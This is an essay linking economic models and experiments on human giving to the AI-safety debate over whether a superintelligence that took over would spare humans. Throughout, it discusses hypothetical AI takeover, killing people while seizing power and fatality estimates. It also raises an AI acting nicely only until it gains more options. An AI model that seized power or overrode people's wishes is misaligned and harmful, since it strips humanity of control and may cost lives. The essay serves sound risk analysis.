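# How people act on weak motives alongside dominant goals, and what this suggests about an AI that cares a little

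## What it means for a weak motive to receive a share

People who pursue one aim above all others usually still give some time, money or effort to aims that matter far less to them. For example, a founder might work for her company nearly all the time and give 2% of her income to a charity for sick children. The company is her *dominant goal* because it takes most of her time, money and effort, and she usually puts it first when her aims conflict. Helping the children is a *weak motive*, something she values for its own sake but much less than the company. Psychologists and economists have measured parts of this familiar pattern for decades, mostly without thinking about AI.

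Some writers on AI safety have begun to lean on it. Suppose a very powerful AI cared a great deal about some goal of its own and a little about human beings. If it behaved like the founder, it would set aside a small share of its resources for them, and a small share of an enormous total might be enough for people to live well. (The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares disagree about whether to expect this.)

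A motive's *weight* is how much it counts in someone's preferences, and its *share* is the fraction of their resources that goes to it. Even in people, the weight does not determine the share. If concern for the children makes up about 2% of what the founder cares about, they could still get an eighth of her resources or nothing at all. An accountant could read the share off her bank statements, but the weight is harder to measure because one has to infer it from many choices.

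### One weight, several shares

The founder divides her budget between *g*, units of progress on her main goal, and *h*, units of help for the children. At first, a unit of either costs a dollar. Her weights are 0.98 on *g* and 0.02 on *h*, so if she had equal amounts of the two, she would trade one unit of progress for 49 units of help (0.98 divided by 0.02). The weights don't determine how that rate shifts once she has a lot of progress and hardly any help. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which describes how readily an agent gives up one valued thing for another when their relative price changes.

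Start with the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

U = g^0.98 · h^0.02

Here the rate at which she will trade progress for help changes in proportion to the ratio of the amounts she has. When she has 49 times as much progress as help, one more unit of either is worth the same to her, so she has no reason to shift another dollar. Help therefore gets one dollar in fifty, or 2%, whatever her income. Its price doesn't change the share either, because if help becomes half as expensive, she buys twice as much of it with the same money. This is a *stable share* in the full sense, one that stays about the same as resources and prices change. People seem to have this case in mind when they go from "she cares a little" to "she gives a little".

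Cobb-Douglas is one member of a wider family, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

U = (0.98·g^ρ + 0.02·h^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The founder again stops shifting money when the last dollar does equal good on both sides, which now happens when g/h = 49^σ. Help therefore receives a share of 1/(1 + 49^σ). At σ = 1 this is the Cobb-Douglas 2%. It rises to 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%, at σ = 0.5 and falls to 1/(1 + 2,401), or about 0.04%, at σ = 2. The weight on helping is 0.02 in all three cases, yet the largest share is about 300 times the smallest. Near σ = 0, where she wants the two things only in equal amounts, help gets nearly half of the money.

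These shares don't depend on how rich the founder is, but they do depend on price, except at σ = 1. If help costs *p* times as much as progress, its share becomes 1/(1 + 49^σ · p^(σ−1)). Halving the cost of help doubles its tiny share for the founder with σ = 2, because she readily moves money to wherever it buys more. For the founder with σ = 0.5, the same discount lowers the share from 12.5% to 9.2%, because she can now get nearly the amount of help she wants for less.

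Push σ up without limit and preferences become linear:

U = 0.98·g + 0.02·h

Now a dollar of progress is always worth 0.98 to her and a dollar of help 0.02, however much progress she already has, so she spends nothing on help. She still cares about the children and would gladly accept free help for them. But she would spend her own money on help only if a unit of it cost less than about one forty-ninth as much as a unit of progress, and then she would switch her whole budget to it.

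The last form has no weight of 0.02 in it, only a constant that makes it agree with Cobb-Douglas at an income of $100,000:

U = g + 2000·ln(h)

One more unit of help is worth 2,000/h, which drops below the value of a unit of progress once she has bought 2,000 units. She therefore stops after spending $2,000, which is 2% of $100,000 but 0.0002% of $1 billion. Helping is a *satiable motive* here, meaning one that takes little or nothing more once a certain amount has gone to it. How much she gives depends heavily on which motive is satiable. If it is progress on the company instead, say with U = h + 98,000·ln(g), she still gives $2,000 out of $100,000, but she gives all except $98,000 out of $1 billion.

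| Preferences | Share for help at $100,000 | Share at $1 billion | Share at $100,000 if help costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CES, σ = 2 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g + 2000·ln(h) | 2% | 0.0002% | 2% |

The founder with Cobb-Douglas preferences and the founder with the logarithm look identical at $100,000, even when the price of help changes. Someone who watched either of them for years at that income could not tell which she was. Only a large change in her wealth would separate them, and an AI that came to control far more than any person has would be a very large change indeed. (The weight also depends on the units. Count help in parcels of a different size and, outside Cobb-Douglas, the number changes, which is one more reason not to treat 0.02 as a deep fact about her.)

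### The formulas and real givers

Economists fit the same CES formula to real choices, mostly from the *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum with another who has no say. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, eight or eleven times each. They varied what a token was worth to each person, which changed the price of giving. About 43% of the students followed a textbook pattern exactly. Andreoni and Miller sorted the rest into clusters and estimated a weight and an elasticity for each cluster.

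People who care more about others do not always give more, as two of the clusters show. Students who leaned towards equal payoffs put a weight of 0.35 on the other person, with an elasticity of about 0.74. Students who leaned towards sending tokens wherever they were worth most put a higher weight on the other person, 0.42, with an elasticity of about 3.0. The estimates imply that when giving a dollar costs a dollar, the first group gives away 38% of the budget and the second 28%. When giving costs half as much, the first group gives away 34% and the second 62%.

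How much people give also depends on the experiment's set-up. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the average gift at equal prices was 23% of the budget, but they note two studies with stricter anonymity in which it was 9.2% and 15%. It also matters whether the dictator may take money as well as give it. Christoph Engel's large 2011 survey of dictator games found no significant effect of that option, but a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann, listed among the replications in FORRT's *Dictator games*, did find one, while upholding most of the rest of the survey. A gift in the laboratory is therefore evidence that a weak motive affected behaviour in one set-up, but it is a poor measure of the motive's strength.

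The CES formula also assumes that the share does not change with the size of the budget, so a good fit to choices over a few dollars does not show that the same student would give the same fraction of a fortune.

### Steady averages, unsteady people

Suppose a survey finds that a population gives away 2% of its income every year. This could mean that every person gives 2%, that two people in a hundred give everything and the rest give nothing, or that each person gives away a whole year's income once every fifty years and nothing in between. The average is the same in each case, but each person's motive to give receives a small, stable share of their income only in the first.

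In Andreoni and Miller's classroom experiment, students passed an average of 20% of their tokens when giving cost three times as much as keeping, and 32% when it cost a third as much. This mild average response to a ninefold change in price hid large differences between students. Forty never gave anything. Another 25 always equalised the payoffs, which takes 75% of the tokens when giving is expensive and 25% when it is cheap. Another 11 gave nothing when giving was expensive and everything when it was cheap. The equalisers and the maximisers moved in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, so the averages alone might suggest preferences not far from Cobb-Douglas. Andreoni and Miller warn that a model which predicts the aggregate well may not explain any individual.

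In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) gave 76 Berkeley students 50 such decisions each and fitted the CES formula to each student separately. On average, the students spent 21% of their budgets on the other person. Setting aside those who were almost wholly selfish or too inconsistent to fit left 45. Five of these (11%) were close to Cobb-Douglas, giving a roughly constant share whatever the price, as the founder's steady 2% requires. Another 22 (49%) fell between Cobb-Douglas and linear, so they gave a smaller share as giving became more expensive. Fourteen (31%) were less willing to substitute than Cobb-Douglas implies, so they gave a larger share. The remaining four were at the two extremes.

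The same problem arises over time. Psychologists call a process *ergodic* when the pattern across people matches the pattern within each person, and many processes are not ergodic. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (2026) reports that faster people tend to be more accurate, although each person becomes less accurate when hurrying. *Mental health and socio-cognitive predictors of adherence to COVID-19 social distancing rules* reports a similar mismatch in giving. When adolescents in England twice split a hypothetical £5 with a charity, the average split hardly moved, from 64.0% to 61.8%. But the correlation between a person's two answers was only 0.47, where 1 would mean that the first answer fully predicted the second. Many of them had changed their answers, and the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out.

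Sometimes average giving changes over time too. In *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, economics students gave away 32.4% of €5 at the start of their first year and 17.8% seven months later, and the correlation between the two rounds was 0.33. Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017), in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, brought the same 40 dictators back twice at four-week intervals. In that small sample, giving fell from wave to wave, and the people who stuck to their decisions were mostly purely selfish ones who gave nothing.

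In games of cooperation, where each player's payoff depends on what others do, behaviour looks steadier across a group than in individuals. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) describes a study in which Volk and colleagues sorted people into cooperative types three times over five months. The mix of types stayed much the same, but nearly half of the individuals changed type at least once. By contrast, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017), with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, found cooperative behaviour stable across settings and over time, and took this as support for a general disposition to help. Both findings can be true, because someone can remain more generous than their neighbour for years while the amount they give varies a good deal, and it's the amount that matters for the question about AI.

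Much of the psychological evidence on weak motives comes as *effect sizes* (d or g), which express the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) notes that Jacob Cohen, who proposed these benchmarks, called them arbitrary. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (2026) cites lower figures for social psychology, 0.15 for small and 0.36 for medium. Because effect sizes compare averages, a treatment that lowers donations by 0.2 standard deviations may have led everyone to give slightly less, or a few people to stop giving.

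### Why human motives might be evidence about AI

One argument for applying this evidence about people to machines comes from *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. On their account, the genome supplies crude reward circuitry rather than a detailed list of human values, and people develop most of their values through experience. When something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it. Over time this produces *shards*, learned influences on decisions that are active in the kinds of situation where reinforcement built them up. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the thoughts that preceded it (visiting the friend, telling a joke) grow stronger, and the person develops a "friendship-shard" that draws them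 to the friend's company whenever the friend is near. An adult is then a collection of such influences, some strong and some weak. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too, so the same might apply to AI. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) makes this connection before checking the theory against psychology and neuroscience. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Pope drew a stronger parallel, saying that brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what they will encounter next, with a smaller amount of reward-based learning on top. If that is right, humans are the best-studied product of this kind of training, and their habit of giving weak motives some share is a reason to expect a similar habit in a trained AI.

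Shard theory also complicates the founder's arithmetic, because an influence that is active only in certain situations doesn't have a fixed weight of 0.02. It may count for a lot when a sick child is in front of her and for nothing during a funding round. If so, the share it receives over a year depends on how often each situation comes up.

Knowing that an AI cares a little about people is therefore not enough to predict what it would leave them. The most obvious unknown is whether its giving would keep pace as it gets richer or level off like the founder's $2,000. What the giver wants also matters, because a token gift may be enough for someone who mainly wants to have helped. One good act might also make the next more or less likely. In the formulas, the two goals compete only for money, but in life the weak motive can also get in the way of the strong one. A pledge or a fixed rule might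 protect a share that preferences alone would give up. Nearly all the evidence comes from humans, so it is also unclear how much of it would apply to an AI.

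## Two views of what human kindness implies for an AI

Christiano and Soares argued about this in 2023, in a long written exchange that several other people working on AI safety joined. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds much the same view. All three think it would be terrible for humanity to lose control of the future to AI. Christiano disagrees with the other two about whether a powerful AI that took over the world, without the goals its developers intended, would still care enough about the people alive at the time to leave them something to live on.

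### Christiano's case for a small share

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He thinks this is fairly common among people. He says they care a little about what cows want, and when they kill cows they do it for a real gain. He thinks humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on giving weak agents what they want. A trillionth would be about $100 a year for all of humanity, and people would spend far more than that on all sorts of things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

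Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because industry growing at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and he thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against people would determine whether the AI spared them.

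He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. But he estimated that humans, the only minds of this kind anyone has observed, spend more than a millionth. Being that confident therefore means expecting AI to be a million times less kind than humans.

Christiano doubts that anyone knows enough about minds to say this. Human motives are messy and numerous, and an AI's may be too, in which case there would be many chances for one of them to be kind. If each motive an AI acquires had a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, independently of the rest, an AI with a single motive would almost certainly lack kindness. An AI with a million motives would have a 63% chance of at least one kind motive, and an AI with ten million would be nearly certain to have one. These figures depend on the motives being independent. If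 they all grew from one source, they would tend to be kind or unkind together, and having more of them would hardly raise the chance of a kind one.

He adds that selection barely acts on motives this small. Evolution and training both weed out traits that hinder an agent too much, but a motive that uses a millionth of the agent's resources hardly hinders it. Whether such a motive exists therefore depends on quirks of how minds form, and he thinks the human example is better evidence about those quirks than any theory.

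One could accuse Christiano of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, which is choosing the target after seeing where the shots landed. Every intelligent species might notice its own oddities and expect to find them elsewhere. Christiano replies that this would be a fair complaint about art, which interests people only because they happen to like it. But any species that built a powerful AI would have to ask whether the AI would kill it, so humans didn't pick the question to suit themselves. He is also unpersuaded by the objection that developers don't know how to give an AI good values, since humans evolved to be kind without anyone intending it.

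He still thinks an AI takeover would have roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Much of that risk comes from AIs that kill people while seizing power or fighting each other, or because human survival conflicts with some preference they have about humans. He is talking only about tiny amounts of kindness, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort but not a real sacrifice. He also thinks an AI is more likely to let people survive because it sees some advantage in cooperating, for example with other civilisations that care about humans, than because it is simply kind. He objects when people say that death is practically certain after a takeover, since a 50% chance is already alarming enough.

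### Weight, share and some numbers

Christiano describes an agent's kindness both as the fraction of its resources that it would spend on weak agents and as how highly it weighs their wishes against its other preferences. He seems to treat the two as roughly equivalent, and for the founder with Cobb-Douglas preferences they are. But an AI with linear preferences could give human welfare a weight of a millionth and still leave people nothing. Such an AI wouldn't care that Earth is a tiny fraction of what it owns, because a tiny fraction of the reachable universe can still be a whole galaxy.

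Ryan Greenblatt, who supported Christiano in the exchange, gets around this by defining a small motivation as a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of everything one has, however much that is. The argument then works, but only for an AI whose concern for people grows with its wealth. Whether human concern grows this way is an empirical question.

Greenblatt later put numbers on his view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks an AI that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, including cases where somebody else, perhaps an alien civilisation, would give it something in return. He puts the chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that small motivations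 exist and suffice. He still expects about half of all living people to die after a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, partly because a small motivation would do little to restrain an AI that found killing useful for gaining power.

A reader who found this reasoning sensible still put the chance of an AI caring a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance of such care coming from training at only about 1%. Since two people can follow the same argument and reach estimates of 85% and 15%, the argument does little to determine the probability.

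Redwood Research also lists ways an AI could have a small motivation and still not act on it. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay far more than the loss of a billionth of its resources. Competing AIs might be unable to accept the delay. Or the AI might never get round to it. Greenblatt remarks that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to whatever else they are doing, because doing anything at all takes some effort. This complicates arguments from human behaviour, since most people would agree that some cause deserves ten cents of their money, but almost nobody sends it.

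### What the Arnault comparison shows

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputes the claim, made by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. It compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit, giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich.

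In the discussion under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum version of the same essay, one objector pointed out that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. A defender replied that the essay addresses a specific argument, which goes from "the AI doesn't value us" to "it will leave us alone anyway". Arnault's gifts don't support that argument, because they went to causes he values.

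Yudkowsky also limits the comparison to goals in which the agent has no interest. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and his desire for the cookie would explain the purchase far more than his fortune would. In the founder's budget, a motive with zero weight gets a zero share at any level of wealth. Christiano can accept this, since his argument is about an AI with a small interest in people, and the comparison doesn't show that a small interest gets nothing.

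If an AI did care about people, it could keep them alive with relatively little energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could live on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

He makes one further point that does bear on Christiano's argument. Suppose Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another until his money ran out. He would pay for about 2.2 billion things, but vastly more things are possible, so any particular one would probably get nothing. The same reasoning applies to an AI with millions of stray motives. Whether one of them is likely to be kindness depends on how much rarer kindness is than one in a million, and the calculation above assumed an answer. Christiano replies that kindness turned up in the only case anyone has seen, so it can't be as rare as a randomly chosen goal.

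### Caring in the wrong way

Soares and Yudkowsky's main objection is about the content of an AI's concern for people. They set it out most fully in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They argue that giving an AI part of human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with all of them at a low weight would behave like the founder whose dominant goal is satiable. Once its other motives were satisfied, it would act on its concern for people, and that concern would be the right sort. An AI with only parts of human values might never do anything that people would want, however many resources it gained.

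They imagine an AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could presumably get novelty right too. But the example shows that a mind can share nearly all of our values and still produce a future that nobody would choose. For the same reason, they warn against reading too much into good behaviour. Acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice, because it may have many different reasons for acting that way, and some of them would lead it to behave differently once it had more options.

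They then grant most of Christiano's position for the sake of argument. They suppose that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, that one of them is for "free people getting what they want", and that the AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They still expect a bad result, because the AI's other preferences would affect how it satisfied this one. Similarly, many people who want to preserve nature would, given enough power, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive, so the nature they preserved would be altered. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

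The damage this does depends on what the other preferences are about. Suppose the founder with Cobb-Douglas preferences and $100,000 is choosing where to send her $2,000. A clinic would do the children the most good. Giving them her company's tablets would do a tenth less good but would also advertise the company. She should prefer the tablets if the advertising is worth more than about $210 to her. But if the tablets did the children only 1% as much good as the clinic, the advertising would have to be worth about $9,700, nearly five times what she is giving. Ordinary side benefits can therefore make the help slightly less effective, but they will rarely ruin it. A strong wish about the children themselves is more dangerous, because if she badly wanted them all to become programmers, she might spend the whole gift on something they would hate.

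The argument is strongest if an AI also has other preferences specifically about humans that are stronger than its kindness. This is plausible, since humans appear throughout its training. Redwood Research lists this as a way an AI could come to want to do something terrible to people, but gives it only about an 8% chance of causing large-scale deaths. Greenblatt's reason for the low estimate is that an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans who happen to be alive.

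Even with no distortion, "people getting what they want" can mean many things. *If Anyone Builds It* lists some unpleasant possibilities, which Soares and Yudkowsky present as examples, not forecasts. An AI might grant every wish anyone makes, within some energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began, even after people had outgrown those values. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because there are so many of them.

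They say we don't usually think of such readings because we mostly deal with other humans, who share so many of our assumptions that an innocent request rarely goes badly wrong.

### Whether people are pseudokind

Soares thought "kindness" had too many connotations, so he used *pseudokindness* to mean spending some resources on giving existing weaker agents what they want, as Christiano had described. He agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on this in precisely the right way, the people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that humans are pseudokind even at the level of a millionth, and if they aren't, Christiano loses his only example.

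Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship, because he would like that better. He expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach the aliens about friendship instead of giving them what they asked for. He argues that an agent can care about something and still spend nothing on it if there is something very similar that it likes more.

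*Pseudokindness* is therefore a stricter standard than generosity. A parent who pays for piano lessons that the child hates is being generous but not pseudokind. Most figures on charitable giving show only that money went to somebody else, so they don't distinguish pseudokindness from generosity.

*Pessimistic Shard Theory* argues that if an AI acquires human-like motives through training, its partial care could be worse than none, because it might care enough to keep people alive but too little to let them live well. One of its examples is an adult child who won't let a dying parent die, but also won't put the parent ahead of work or relaxation, and settles for a bad nursing home. A reader objected that most such harm comes from failing to foresee consequences, and that a more intelligent agent would foresee them better. That may be true of some of the essay's other examples, such as support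 for rent ceilings. But the adult child often knows what the nursing home is like, and greater intelligence wouldn't change how much the child cares about the parent's comfort.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks that Soares makes helping sound far harder than it is. If ordinary people were trying to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the proposed help, they would try something else. He allows that some utilitarians might go ahead with a plan that the beneficiaries thought as bad as murder, but he expects most people would ask the beneficiaries first, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them.

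Christiano asks Soares to imagine a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. Its members can talk to humans, and humans have no reason to kill them. One member hopes that the humans, who seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, will let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look and will transform it into something no better than death. Christiano finds the first prediction much more believable, because people who try to respect others' wishes usually give some weight to letting them run their own lives.

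Soares was picturing something more gradual. The creatures' preferences might not be very consistent, so they could agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. His example is teenagers, many of whom have silly philosophies and might commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power. He thinks that to avoid this, a helper would have to work out what the creatures would want if they were wiser and better informed, which Yudkowsky calls their *extrapolated volition*. He doubts that an AI would care about that by accident. Christiano answers that a helper doesn't need to do all this just to avoid killing everyone.

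Others in the exchange suggested doing less. If you are afraid of ruining the aliens by granting their wishes, one of them asked, why not leave them alone? Vladimir Nesov, another participant, proposed that strict non-intervention is the first approximation to pseudokindness. An AI of this sort would set aside some resources for people and otherwise keep out of their affairs. This deals with many of the bad readings, since an AI that doesn't manage people's lives can't manage them badly. (It wouldn't stop people from harming each other with whatever the AI had left them.)

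The argument shifted Soares's view a little. He came to think there might be at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing people around, perhaps warping them to suit its preferences, because minds might commonly end up with preferences about existing agents. He could believe that many minds would arrive at an idea as simple as "grant their wishes, within a budget". He was much more sceptical that they would arrive at "do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way", which he thinks depends on many details particular to humans. Yudkowsky would add that human kindness itself depended on conditions that AI training lacks.

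### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka objected to Christiano on different grounds. He grants that an AI of roughly human ability might care about the wishes of existing beings, although he thinks it unlikely. But he doesn't expect this concern to keep its present form once the AI is far more intelligent and has thought hard about what it values. "Existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" seem to him to be rough human concepts that a better understanding might replace.

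For example, he suspects that after enough thought he himself would no longer see why kindness should favour the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over all those who could exist instead. He also compares the AI to modern people as seen by someone from a pre-modern society, who might be shocked that we do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Our concern went elsewhere because we stopped believing that the word "gods" referred to anything, not because we decided to be cruel to them. An AI might come to regard "what humans want" in the same way.

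Christiano took this to be a prediction about people as much as about AI. If Habryka is right, humans who thought for long enough would also want to replace existing creatures with something better. Christiano doesn't believe humanity would lose 99% of its kindness towards existing agents just by thinking. He called the attitude Habryka describes utilitarian, or at least impartial between those who exist and those who might, and said it is rare outside utilitarian circles. Habryka felt this missed his point, which was that people would find out what their kindness had been about, rather than give it up for some other value.

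Greenblatt sided with Christiano. He could imagine agreeing, on reflection, to give up his own existence for a better use of the resources, but he didn't think he would impose this on people who wanted to live, and he expected most humans to feel the same. He also thought that many agents would make deals or binding commitments before they finished reflecting, so their earlier preferences might still have effects after they changed their minds.

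Another reply, drawing on shard theory, argued that a shard for respecting weak agents needn't push for extreme respect, just as a nice person doesn't search for the action that maximises niceness. The shard might also influence the AI's reflection, by making the AI wary of conclusions that would lead to killing everyone. It is hard to say how far this would protect a weak shard from stronger ones that would benefit from its removal. Both sides are extrapolating a long way from how people change their minds now, since nobody has observed a person reflecting for a thousand years.

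### Carlsmith on the fragility of value

Yudkowsky's older claim that value is fragile underlies many of these worries. The claim is that if an agent's values differ even slightly from ours and it pursues them hard enough, the result will be worthless to us. The usual argument starts with two sets of values, ours and a slightly wrong one, that rank familiar situations in nearly the same way. Under both, feeding a hungry child is good and robbing one is bad. A powerful agent then searches through every possible arrangement of matter for the one that scores highest on the slightly wrong set. That arrangement will be far from anything familiar, and the two rankings may be largely unrelated there. If they are, the winning arrangement is about as good for us as one picked at random, and most random arrangements contain nothing we care about.

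The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, points out that this argument applies equally to people, whose values also differ from each other. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include one in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever and one in which they live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with either. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would ideally fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, might prefer it empty, even though the two groups think alike and read the same blogs. If small differences in values are fatal, then most humans are "paperclippers" to one another, a term taken from the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you shouldn't trust even your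 own future self, because reading a book may have changed your values a little.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, given such power, would do much better than paperclips. If so, something must stop the argument from applying to them. People might converge on similar values if they thought for long enough, though he notes that this is a convenient hypothesis nobody has properly defended. Or their selfish wants might at some point be satisfied, leaving room for broader ones, and he asks whether an AI could be made to have wants that can be satisfied too. If the argument fails for humans, the reason may show how strongly it applies to an AI.

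The argument from the fragility of value also concerns a future that somebody else has optimised according to slightly wrong values, so it applies less to an AI that leaves people a small region and lets them run it. Such an AI would optimise everything else, and its mistaken idea of a good human life would do much less harm in that region. Fragility is a serious problem for an AI that cares about people by arranging their lives for them. Humans provide plenty of examples of both kinds of care, and it is an open question which is more typical.

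### The claims about people

The two sides rely on a number of claims about human beings, and psychologists and economists have tested several of them.

- **Giving grows with wealth.** Christiano compares fractions, so he needs people to go on giving a similar fraction as they get richer, although even a fixed amount might keep everyone alive.
- **Helpers want what the recipient wants.** Soares thinks that people would rather improve others according to their own ideas.
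- **Helpers change course when the recipient objects.** Christiano's answer to the worry about bad readings depends on this.
- **A small concern lasts from one decision to the next.** Both sides talk about kindness as a fairly steady quantity.
- **People act on small concerns even when it is inconvenient.** Christiano says that we don't harm weak creatures for trivial gains. Greenblatt's remark about tiny priorities suggests that we often neglect them for no gain at all.
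- **Early commitments hold.** Greenblatt expects promises to carry some present concerns past the point where an agent would still choose them.
- **Kindness survives careful thought.** Christiano and Greenblatt think that most people would still want to spare existing creatures after long reflection, and Habryka doubts it.
- **Human kindness doesn't need unusual conditions.** Yudkowsky thinks that it does, and if so the other claims could all be true of people and tell us little about an AI.

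## Whether giving keeps pace with wealth

As the founder gets richer, her giving could stay at $2,000, keep pace with her income or grow faster than her income, depending on which of her motives, if any, is satiable. Telling these cases apart requires comparing how fast giving grows with how fast the giver's resources grow. Christiano's argument works best if giving keeps pace, or at least doesn't fall far behind.

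### National totals

Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, 3.0% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to Giving USA's *U.S. charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Of that, $117 billion came from foundations, $62 billion from bequests and $44 billion from companies. Living individuals gave the remaining $394 billion, which was 1.7% of Americans' disposable income. That share peaked at 2.4% in 2000 and 2005, according to *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026), from the charity monitor Give.org. At the peak rate, individuals would have given about $160 billion more in 2025.

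The long record is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person has a fixed amount in mind. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that total giving has grown by an average of 2.7% a year after inflation. That is much faster than the population has grown. Income per head has risen considerably over the past four decades, while the percentage that people give has stayed within a fairly narrow range. But individuals' giving hasn't kept up with their income since 2005, as the share they give has fallen from 2.4% to 1.7%, a drop of more than a quarter.

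Some of that fall may have little to do with wealth. Religious giving is the largest category, at 23% of the total, and it has barely grown since 2005. If Americans have simply become less attached to their churches, a poorer country might have seen the same decline. The route that money takes has changed too. Individuals supplied 80% of all giving in the late 1980s and 64% in 2025, and rich people often give through wills and foundations. (A dollar that goes into a foundation can count as an individual's gift in one year and as the foundation's gift in a later one, so the totals are an untidy measure of anybody's generosity.)

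Fewer Americans now give, and wealthier donors supply a growing share of individual donations, according to Give.org. In its 2023 survey, 59% of people with household incomes above $70,000 who had stopped giving agreed that others with significantly more money should give instead. People like them could stop giving without caring any less, because they think someone else will give.

In Germany, the proportion of people who donated fell from 46.8% in 2017 to 43.3% in 2019, according to Schulz-Sandhof and Schupp (2022) in *Charitable giving and income*. But when the survey added a sample of very wealthy people, its estimate of total donations for 2019 rose from €9.7 billion to €10.3 billion, which shows how much the total can depend on a small group. In both countries, fewer people are giving while the total goes up. A national percentage can therefore stay roughly level while a growing number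 of people stop giving.

### Households with different incomes

Several studies comparing richer and poorer households have found a U-shaped curve, in which the poorest give the largest percentage of their income, those in the middle give the least, and the rich fall in between. Taken at face value, this would mean that a weak motive receives a smaller share of people's income as they leave poverty and regains some of that share when they become rich.

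In *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, Meer and Priday (2021) make a good case that much of the left side of the U comes from counting wealthy people with low incomes as poor. They used a survey of the same 10,665 American households, repeated every other year from 2000 to 2016. In EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020), Priday reports that households with incomes up to $11,200 appeared to give over 33% of their income on average, while all the others averaged 1.84%. But the lowest group includes rich retirees who live on their savings. A retiree with $2 million in the bank and an income of $10,000 who gives away $20,000 has given 200% of her income, and a few people like her are enough to pull up the group's average.

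Tax data make this worse because American tax returns record donations only for households that itemise them, and a low-income household has little reason to itemise unless it gives a lot.

After Meer and Priday adjusted for outliers, average giving was between 1.44% and 2.01% of income in every income group. The top group had an average income of $414,400, so the percentage stays roughly level across about a fortyfold range of income. This is the best evidence for a stable share, although it compares different people rather than the same people as their incomes change. Priday told Philanthropy Daily that the percentage does rise with wealth, so a household with large savings gives more of its income than one with the same income and no savings.

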